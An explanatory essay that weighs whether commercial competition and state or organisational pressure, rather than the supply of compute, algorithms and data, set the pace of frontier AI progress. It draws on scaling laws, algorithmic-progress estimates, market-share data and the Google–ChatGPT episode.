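# Whether competition and institutional pressure, rather than data, drive AI progress

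## What it means for something to drive AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly for more than a decade. Much of the attention goes to general-purpose models, programs that can write text and computer code, analyse images and carry out tasks on a computer. The most capable models at a given time, and the few developers that build them, make up the frontier. It is widely agreed that developers improve these models by using more computing power, better algorithms and better data, but people disagree about what sets the pace. It could be the supply of those inputs, or the commercial rivalry, government urgency and organisation of research that lead people to pay for the inputs and use them well.

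*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents, which are models that can use software tools over many steps, on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields of digital work. The best agent matched a human professional on fewer than 3% of them. Thirteen months later, Anthropic released a new frontier model, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before its release, the model helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. It also reports that the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it out so that a computer can check every step. These tasks differ from the freelance projects, so they can't measure the improvement exactly, but it was plainly large. One explanation is that Anthropic had more chips and better data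 than the year before. Another is that it bought the chips and data because it would otherwise have lost customers to OpenAI and Google, which were selling competing models. Both explanations could be true, which is the main reason it is hard to say what drove the improvement.

### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how developers build a modern model. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Developers first collect an enormous body of text, images and other material, and remove duplicates and harmful content. During pre-training, the network works through this material, typically trying to predict the next fragment of a text, and a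 training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce each error. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Pretraining produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is poor at doing what a user asks. In post-training, developers improve this by training the model further on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, so reinforcement learning on these tasks needs few human judges. Developers have also found that a model does better on hard problems if it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more computation each time someone uses it.

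The three inputs to AI progress are compute, algorithms and data. Compute means both the amount of calculation used to train or run a model and the chips that supply it. A developer with ten times as many chips can train a larger model on more text in the same time. Algorithms are the procedures used to train and run a model, including the design of the network. The transformer, the design behind most leading models, has a mechanism for picking out which words in a passage bear most on the meaning of the others. It brought large gains in translation and then in many other tasks. Data is the material the model learns from. A general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images should get better at reading scans.

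The three are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Bengio and colleagues illustrate an algorithmic advance with OpenAI's GPT-5, which outscored the earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. But better data would have produced the same pattern, and developers disclose too little about their training for outsiders to tell the two causes apart. An essay from the research group Epoch AI therefore counts both as software progress, meaning the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability.

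Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also makes it hard to separate data from compute. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, a small language model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of its larger teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. This is nominally a gain from data, but that data depended on the compute already used to train BERT.

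Capability, which all these inputs are supposed to raise, is what a system can do. Researchers mostly measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Another measure is the length of the longest software jobs, in hours of a skilled person's time, that agents complete at least 80% of the time. Benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability, sometimes because the test questions were in its training data, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between performance on tests and usefulness at work. This is a good reason to give weight to measures built from paid projects, such as the *Remote Labor Index*.

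### Immediate and underlying causes

Somebody has to pay for the chips, hire the people who devise the algorithms and commission the data. Behind every input, then, there is a decision, and behind the decision a motive. The motive at issue here is pressure, a convenient word for whatever makes developers or states hurry: commercial competition, rivalry between states, or official urgency. The causal chain runs like this:

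pressure → money, talent and management attention → compute, algorithms and data → capability

Suppose a rival releases a better model for programmers and large customers start to switch. The chief executive moves researchers from long-range projects to programming, and the board approves a new data centre. The researchers build better training tasks, the data centre allows a larger training run, and the next model scores higher. Any of these steps can fail. The company cannot buy more chips if the factories have sold their output for the next two years, and a frightened management may spend the money on advertising instead. The process can also start without pressure, when curiosity or the prospect of profit in an empty market leads a company to spend more. Once the better model is released, it brings in revenue that pays for more chips and puts pressure on the rival.

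Economists have faced a similar problem in explaining why some countries are rich. Older growth models attributed wealth to new technology and the accumulation of capital and skills. In *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) call these only "proximate" causes. They quote an earlier remark by Douglass North and Robert Thomas that innovation, education, capital and the like "are not causes of growth; they are growth", and look for the fundamental cause in institutions such as property rights, which determine whether people have a reason to invest.

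In AI, an immediate cause of progress changes the model itself, as a larger training run does, while an underlying cause explains why somebody made that change. More compute does cause better models, and it may be the cause that matters to an official deciding whether to restrict chip sales. Inputs can also run short in ways that more motivation can't fix, at least not soon, because a chip factory takes years to build and the supply of good text is limited.

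Competition and data can both contribute to the same advance. If a developer bought a better dataset because its rival had one, competition prompted the purchase and the dataset improved the model, so it would be a mistake to credit only one of them. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) traced the long confusion over nature and nurture to this kind of mistake, in which people treat two causes that act together as alternatives. It still makes sense to ask what would happen if one of the two changed. Progress might slow if the rivals vanished while chips and data stayed on sale, or if good data ran out while the rivals competed as hard as ever.

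### The counterfactual test

Those questions have a standard form: change one factor, hold the others fixed, and ask how the pace changes. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, gives a precise version. The efficacy of a cause C for an effect E is

E(C & W₁) − E(C₀ & W₀)

where C₀ is a baseline level of the cause, often its absence, and W₁ and W₀ are the background conditions, which should be as nearly alike as the case permits. For AI, E is the pace of progress. If C is today's level of commercial competition, its efficacy is today's pace minus the pace there would have been at some lower level of competition.

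The baseline matters a good deal, because there is no reason to expect that removing one of five frontier developers would have the same effect on AI progress as removing all but one.

Holding "the others" fixed also needs care when the factors form a chain. Pressure affects capability through the inputs, so a test that removed the pressure but kept compute, algorithms and data exactly as they were would find no effect, whether or not pressure mattered. Northcott allows for this by giving the background two labels, because switching a cause off changes other things too. A test of an underlying cause therefore holds fixed the conditions that don't depend on it, such as the state of chip manufacturing or the stock of published science, and lets the inputs that developers choose to buy fall.

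Back-up causes are a further complication. In an example Northcott takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson also has a revolver and would have fired if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with nobody firing, but none compared with Watson firing instead. AI development has many such back-ups. If one company had declined to build a large model in a given year, another might have built a similar one a few months later. In that case, the first company's decision mattered little to the pace of progress, even though it caused the model that was actually built. Competition as a whole could still matter enormously, so evidence that a particular firm was dispensable is not evidence that competition was.

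The best natural test is a case where one factor changed and the rest stayed the same. Acemoglu and colleagues use the division of Korea, which gave two halves of one country very different economic institutions. The AI industry has had no comparable split, so the evidence has to come from rougher comparisons.

### Why the shares do not add up

It would be convenient if the test gave each factor a percentage and the percentages came to 100. In general they do not, because the factors multiply. Epoch AI sets out the basic case. If software progress lets a developer reach the same capability with a third of the compute, then each unit of compute is worth three of the old ones, and

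effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from software

Suppose this year's model has four times the training compute of last year's, and software has become three times as efficient. If last year's effective compute was 1 unit, this year's is 12, a gain of 11. With last year's training compute, the figure would have been 3, so under the test, extra compute accounts for 9 of the 11 units, or 82%. With last year's software, it would have been 4, so software accounts for 8 of the 11, or 73%. These shares add up to 155%. Starting from last year and adding each factor separately gives shares that total less than 100%. Compute alone adds 3 units and software alone adds 2, and the other 6 require both.

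In epidemiology, the shares of a disease due to several exposures may sum to more than 100%, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes. Even when exposures don't interact, their joint share can differ from the sum of their separate shares. In a worked example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, no one has both exposures, yet they account for 17% and 37.5% of cases separately and about 44% jointly.

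Logarithms rescue the simple case. On a logarithmic scale multiplication turns into addition, and the twelvefold gain divides into 56% for compute and 44% for software. This is a reasonable thing to do, since researchers usually plot capability against the logarithm of compute anyway. It works only if the efficiency gain is the same at every scale, though, and sometimes it is not. Epoch AI reports experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Moving from the smaller run to the larger one therefore multiplied effective compute by about 124, of which the extra calculation explains 30. The remaining factor of four came from an algorithm that was already there and worked better with more compute behind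 it. Whether to credit that to compute or to algorithms is a matter of bookkeeping. (These runs were tiny by frontier standards, so the exact figures may not hold for a large model.)

Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count the bricks to find how much of the wall each man built. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Pressure and inputs look more like the second case. A developer in a great hurry makes little progress when there are no chips to buy, and having plenty of chips does little for a developer that nobody is paying to use them.

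Northcott also warns that a cause's statistical share depends on which cases are in the sample. In his example, a farmer tries three strains of corn with three fertilisers and finds that the strain changes the height of the plants by 10 centimetres and the fertiliser by 60. Fertiliser seems to matter far more, but with a wider range of strains and a narrower range of fertilisers, the order could reverse. Frontier AI developers all work under heavy competitive pressure, so a study that compared only them could well find that compute explains most of the differences and competition almost none, simply because competition hardly varies among them.

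### Four views of what sets the pace

On the inputs view, AI progresses about as fast as compute, algorithms and data become available, and almost any motivated developer would turn them into capability at roughly that speed. On the commercial view, the pace comes from companies' fear of losing customers, staff and investors to one another. On the state-rivalry view, it comes from competition between governments, above all those of the United States and China, each unwilling to let the other gain a military or economic lead. On the organisational view, the pace depends on how well laboratories choose projects, share findings and concentrate people and chips, so two developers with equal budgets and the same rivals could still advance at quite different speeds.

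## The case that compute, algorithms and data set the pace

The best argument for the inputs view is that developers can predict fairly well how good a language model will be before they train it, using little more than the size of the model and the amount of training text. The prediction doesn't depend on who the developer is, how many rivals it has or how much pressure it faces from its government. If a formula that leaves out motives can forecast the result, then motives matter only through the inputs they lead developers to acquire, and AI progresses as fast as chips, text and better methods become available.

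### What ten times the compute buys

Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used one in 2022:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, where a token is a fragment of text. N is the number of weights, or parameters, in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset were, because most sentences can continue in several ways. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from using a finite model, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from using finite text. Researchers find the constants A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs. The compute for a run is about 6 × N × D arithmetic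 operations.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Suppose a developer starts with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Ten times the compute, split evenly, allows about 3.16 times as many of each, since 3.16 × 3.16 is about 10.

| Compute (operations) | Parameters N | Tokens D | A/Nᵃ | B/Dᵇ | Loss L |
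|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²² | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.162 | 0.281 | 2.133 |
| 1.2 × 10²³ | 32 billion | 632 billion | 0.109 | 0.204 | 2.003 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.074 | 0.148 | 1.912 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.13, and the second, which takes ten times as much additional compute, lowers it by only 0.09. The first increase raises the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives the correct token from 11.8% to 13.5%, against a ceiling of 18.5%. Model size and training data also have to grow together. If the developer had used the first increase entirely for a larger model, with no more text, the loss would have fallen only to 2.045, and no model of any size could have got below 1.971 with those 200 billion tokens.

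Test scores change considerably more than these seemingly tiny improvements. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test. After controlling for developer and release date, they found that ten times the training compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79. A model that scores 50% would therefore score about 69% with ten times the compute and 83% with a hundred times.

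Bengio and colleagues report that the relationship between compute and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) points out that it has also held across changes in network design and arithmetic precision. This pattern is empirical and could break down at larger scales, and a lower loss isn't always worth the money. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted.

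### How fast the inputs have grown

Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5 times a year, algorithmic efficiency 2 to 6 times, and datasets 2.5 times. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports the same fivefold annual growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020, which means a doubling every 5.2 months and a total increase of about 10,000 times. Epoch AI's estimate for language model datasets is higher than Bengio and colleagues' figure, at 3.7 times a year.

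Estimates of software progress have changed the most. The range of 2 to 6 times comes from a study of models up to 2023. A later Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. But that estimate measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, and this can fall quickly while the frontier advances more slowly.

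If software improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold (5 × 3), and on a logarithmic scale compute accounts for 59% of the growth. If software improves tenfold, effective compute grows 50-fold and compute's share drops to 41%. So the data don't show whether compute or software matters more. Either answer is consistent with the inputs view, which counts both as inputs, but the view is incomplete without an explanation of where the software gains come from.

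### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

The standard attempt to divide the credit is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They then took the scaling law and replaced the number of parameters with an effective number that grows over time:

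effective N = N × exp(g × (Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of the model, Y₀ is a reference year and g is the rate at which algorithms make parameters more useful. The formula adjusts the dataset size D in the same way, with its own rate. A later model therefore counts as larger than it is, and fitting the formula to the data gives an estimate of how much larger. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

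Over 2014 to 2023, that rate amounts to a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, which is 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. To divide up the improvement in prediction itself, the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each factor contributes over every order in which the factors can be added. In the earlier example of fourfold compute and threefold software, compute adds 3 units if it comes first and 9 if it comes last, so its Shapley share is 6 units out of 11. By this method, 60–95% of the gains came from larger models and more text, and 5–40% from algorithms. The algorithmic share also fell, from about 41% between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, to only 7% between an early transformer and GPT-3.

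I would not lean hard on these percentages.

Developers enlarged their models and improved their algorithms at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate, and the method can't distinguish better algorithms from better data. It also assumes that every developer has equally good software in a given year. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption biases the result and that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. The 22,000-fold saving comes from extending a trend, not from direct observation.

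Mertens and colleagues reached a similar answer using newer models and a different test. GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of their sample, used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the best at the start, a Meta model. Algorithmic progress common to the whole field was worth a factor of 7.5 over the same period. The growth in compute alone could account for the entire improvement at the frontier. Across all 809 models, though, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, because developers differ a lot in how efficiently they train smaller models.

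### Algorithms that need scale

Ho and colleagues modeled algorithms as improving over time. Gundlach and colleagues ran training experiments to test whether algorithms improve with compute instead. They trained modern transformers, "retro" transformers without four later refinements, and LSTMs on the same collection of web text. The transformers ranged from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs covered a similar range. For each design, the team tuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and plotted the lowest loss that design reached for each amount of compute.

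Most of the individual refinements reduced the compute needed by less than half. Their gains also overlapped, so the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at small scale, not the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. As compute grew, both transformers improved at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM improved more slowly. In the revised version of the paper, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grows from 7.9 times to 29 times (6.3 to 26 in the first version). On the revised curves, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gap by about 1.9.

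The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, its estimate of the compute used to train a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text adds a factor of 3.7, and the remaining innovations bring the total to about 3,360. The first two changes, whose benefits both depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain when measured logarithmically.

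The total of 3,360 comes from a very long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the curve has to hold for another five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes a quarter larger or smaller, while keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM's scaling. The total is therefore little more than an illustration, but the gap does widen within the experiments themselves.

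If the pattern holds at larger scales, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms comes from a few old inventions becoming more valuable as compute grows. Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, illustrates this in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using the paper's earlier figures. With the historical growth in compute, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, and almost all of that would still have come from the transformer.

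More compute may also make good ideas easier to find. Forethought imagines a world that didn't discover the transformer until 2026. Even a badly built transformer might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, rather than the 1,000 of a well-built one, so researchers would be unlikely to overlook it. This would explain why, on the inputs view, it might matter little who invents something. Josephson (2025) gives a real example in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* Multi-query attention, a way of reducing a transformer's memory use, appeared in 2019, but researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, and its value became clear only as models grew.

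Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips.

Past inventions give Davidson some support. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute that each original paper used. Among those that needed a significant amount, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. Yet about half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The inventors of the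 transformer used a single machine with eight older chips.

Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, leaving out failed attempts and later large-scale tests, and could not include closed developers' secret methods. Even so, the finding is a problem for a strong version of the inputs view. A shortage of compute did not stop a small team from inventing the transformer, though it would have stopped them from getting most of the benefit. Compute seems to explain when an idea becomes useful better than when someone thinks of it.

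### The argument from regularity

Training compute has grown at roughly the same rate since 2020, even as the pressure on developers changed. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 4 to 6 times a year (90% range). Four of the ten major developers that Mertens and colleagues list (Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI and 01.AI) were founded after 2020. ChatGPT created a mass market in late 2022, and the United States began to restrict sales of advanced chips to China at about the same time. If pressure set the pace, one would expect progress to have sped up when pressure rose sharply.

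Some measures of capability and efficiency look just as steady. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software tasks that agents complete 80% of the time doubled about every seven months for six years. Ho and colleagues checked whether algorithmic progress had changed speed at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced difference only for 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, although they had too little data to rule out smaller changes. Proponents of the inputs view would expect this steadiness, because chips improve and knowledge accumulates even as competitors enter and leave the field.

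The trends are not all smooth, however. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since. The 2023 surge looks like the industry's reaction to a commercial success. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. Models not trained to reason this way have gained 6 points a year. This change came from a new method, which fits the inputs view better, but it still broke the trend.

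A more serious problem is that the smooth growth depended on people spending more money. Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year. The product is 5.2, close to the whole annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth came from higher spending. If costs kept rising at this rate, a training run would cost more than 500 times as much after five years. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

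A scaling law relates loss to parameters and tokens, not to time, so it doesn't require companies to spend at this rate. Because returns diminish, steady progress requires either ever larger budgets or the repeated doublings of efficiency named in the title of *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*. Research effort follows a similar rule. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that steady technological growth has required more and more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. A straight line on a graph of AI progress may therefore reflect effort that grows much larger every year, and steadily increasing rivalry would produce the same line.

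Rivalry could also smooth the line because the frontier is the best result from several developers. When one has a setback, another's model takes its place on the graph. With a single developer, the same setback would show up as a pause.

Defenders of the inputs view can answer that AI companies can buy only as many chips as manufacturers produce. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world total has grown, but Epoch AI expects that within a few years they may hold a much larger share of that total. Their growth would then depend more directly on chip production, at a time when the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. A company worried about its rivals could still outbid them for chips, but the industry would get few additional chips until manufacturers had built more capacity.

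## The case that commercial competition sets the pace

Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, and a scaling law can't explain why developers chose to spend the money. On the commercial view, competition left them little choice. Customers compare models, so a developer that stops improving loses business even if its product works as well as before. It has to keep buying chips, data and talent, and each improvement it makes puts the same pressure on its rivals.

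### How quickly a model loses its customers

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how fast AI models lose value. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major company and can switch between them by changing a few characters of code. They built a weekly record of sales from February 2024 to October 2026, using archived copies of OpenRouter's public rankings and a data feed for the most recent months. The record covers 358 model versions from 41 developers, with each version's price and benchmark results. Each version is a fixed set of weights that doesn't wear out, so any fall in its market share must have another cause.

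The team followed each version's share of the marketplace's revenue for a year, starting four weeks after launch so that customers had time to adopt it. They counted the 62 versions that ranked in the top tenth for capability at release as frontier models. The median frontier version lost half its share within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty. After a year it had about 4% of its starting share left. In programming, which makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies by use, a frontier version's share halved in nine weeks. In role-play that took about seven months, and in translation the share did not decline.

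To explain these rates, Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly customers respond to capability. In their model of demand, the share of a version that stays the same falls each year, on a logarithmic scale, by

θ × (1 − s) × g

where θ is customers' sensitivity to capability, s is the share the version already holds, and g is the yearly growth in the capability of its alternatives. They put θ at 2.74 per standard deviation of capability, so a lead of one standard deviation multiplies a version's share by about 15. The frontier advances by 1.03 standard deviations a year. The same formula applies to a whole company. A developer with 27% of the market that stopped releasing models would lose share at a rate of 2.74 × 0.73 × 1.03, or about 2.1, which would leave it with roughly an eighth of its share after a year.

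If every company selling closed models stopped improving them at once, each would still lose about 40% of its share to open-weight models in a year. But that calculation assumes open-weight developers would keep advancing at the same speed without stronger closed models to learn from.

A falling share isn't necessarily the work of rivals. The version's own developer may have replaced it, or its service may have become slower. To separate these causes, the team took versions that had been on sale for at least 26 weeks at an unchanged price and assumed that their appeal was constant. Any fall in this group's combined share then measures how much the alternatives have improved, and the team divided each version's loss among the products that gained. For the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, newer models from other companies took 84% of the lost share and the developer's own newer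 models took 14%. Price changes explained almost nothing. If customers tend to stay with one developer, its own successors account for about a third of the decline and rivals for 79%. (The total exceeds 100% because, on this version of the calculation, the old model's own appeal rises slightly.)

The four-fifths figure depends on that reference group. When the team used only versions at least a year old, the part attributed to rivals fell to 53%. The timing of releases doesn't confirm the figure either. A version's share fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival came out, compared with about 21% in the rare four-week periods with no such release. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small difference to crowding. A leading version faces more than one comparable release every two weeks, and customers take over a month to make half of their eventual switch, so earlier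 releases are still having an effect. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the data contain almost no example of a model unaffected by recent rival releases.

### Customers who can leave

OpenRouter's customers find it unusually easy to switch models. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Zhang and colleagues expect the large companies to move more slowly, but consumer products usually switch everyone to a new model on its release day. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that several business leaders are avoiding long commitments to any one model so they can change supplier.

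Data on the wider market also suggest that competition sets the pace. In *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the OECD tracks which models offer the best performance at each price. Over three years, the number of developers with a model in that group rose from two to eight, and a model now stays in it for only a few months.

However, many customers don't want the best model. Tunguz (2026), an investor, calculates that 84% of the tokens sold on OpenRouter come from models that are not state of the art. The six models that handle most of the traffic offer about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. A developer could evidently keep many users without being at the frontier. But if those prices were typical, the other 16% of tokens would still bring in most of the revenue that funds new models.

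A falling share also reduces revenue less in a growing market. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than it had soon after launch. But OpenRouter grew faster than the leading developers. If it had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the fall would have been 67–78%. A company that stopped improving its models might therefore keep much of its income for a while, even as its rivals captured the market's growth. That would worry investors who had paid for growth, but it is a weaker threat than losing 96% of its sales.

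When a version becomes obsolete, developers carry their data, methods and trained staff into the next one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability over its main competitors shrinks by about 40–50% a year, far more slowly than any single version's share of revenue. Even so, they calculate that at least three quarters of developers' annual spending on new versions goes to replacing capability that competitors have made obsolete.

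### Releases as a race

In Zhang and colleagues' model, a developer gains more market share by pulling ahead than it loses by falling behind by the same amount. A developer with 27% of the market that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead of its equally matched rivals raises its share to 46%. If it falls 0.3 behind, its share drops to 14%. Each company therefore has a reason to jump ahead when it can and save its money when it can't, so matching its rivals step for step is never the best plan.

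The researchers treated this as a game between two identical developers. The research frontier advances steadily, and each month both companies decide whether to pay a fixed cost to release a model at that frontier or keep their current one, which falls further behind. They then compared the result with a cartel, in which the two companies maximise their joint profit, and with a planner who also counts the benefit to users.

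| Cost of a release (% of annual market revenue) | Competing developers | Cartel | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 |

The numbers are releases per developer per year. For costs between 1% and 3%, the game has no stable solution of the kind the team looked for. The competitors take turns in the lead and never release in the same month. They release 50% more often than the cartel when a release is cheap, but only about 10% more often when it is expensive. The planner releases most often because better models give users substantial benefits that developers can't charge for. The planner's calculation leaves out any harm that a rushed model might do.

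In this game, the frontier moves at the same speed whatever the companies do. The game can therefore show that rivalry brings a finished advance to customers sooner, but not that rivalry produces the advance.

### Google and ChatGPT

Google's response to ChatGPT is the best-known case of a company that hurried because of a rival. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and by 2022 the company had a conversational model, LaMDA, fluent enough that one of its engineers publicly described it as sentient, but it had not made the model into a widely available product. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the researchers behind Google's chatbot work, had left in 2021. Mogg reports in Digital Trends that they were apparently discouraged by the company's reluctance to take a chance on their work.

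Google had several reasons for its reluctance. John Hennessy, chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, later said Google had not thought the technology was ready to be a product, according to ITPro's *Google's latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*. Fortune (2023) describes bitter internal disputes in which Google forced out prominent researchers who were studying the risks of such models. It adds that the benefits were clearer to Microsoft, which sells office software, than to Google. Google earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have reduced that income.

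OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks Google had reportedly declared a "code red" and asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help. In January 2023, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* recounts that Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft planned to show a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT built in. Bard gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in its first demonstration, and Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% in a day, according to Bouchard's *How Google Went From AI Joke to OpenAI's Biggest Problem* (2026). At its annual conference that May, Google added AI features across its office and cloud software.

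Bard came only 68 days after ChatGPT, and Fortune's report on the launch (2023) confirms that Bard ran on LaMDA. Google already had that model, so competition at first changed what the company was willing to release, not what it could build. Competition may not have changed the launch date by much either. ITPro points out that outsiders don't know whether Google had already planned the launch, although the press had expected it in May.

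Any effect on capability came later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index in March 2025, and by May 2026 Gemini had 900 million regular users, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) reports. By then OpenAI had reportedly declared its own code red over Google. Google might have built the Gemini models anyway, since it had the researchers, the chips and a long-standing ambition to lead in AI. But it had most of those advantages in 2021 too, and the people who wanted to use them to make a product left the company.

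### What the people inside say

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. Their stated reason was that every company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (full text in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The letter had 1,224 signatures a day later and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

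Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that all the companies might prefer that everyone slowed down, but they keep going because each expects to lose customers and influence if it slows down alone. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a formal model with the same result, in which adding firms makes development faster and more dangerous.

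Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made similar arguments in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and argues that companies need to coordinate so that they can slow down without giving up their commercial position. Anthropic's strategy has been to lead the industry and so pull it towards safer practices, for example by recruiting people who then tell other companies why they turned them down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

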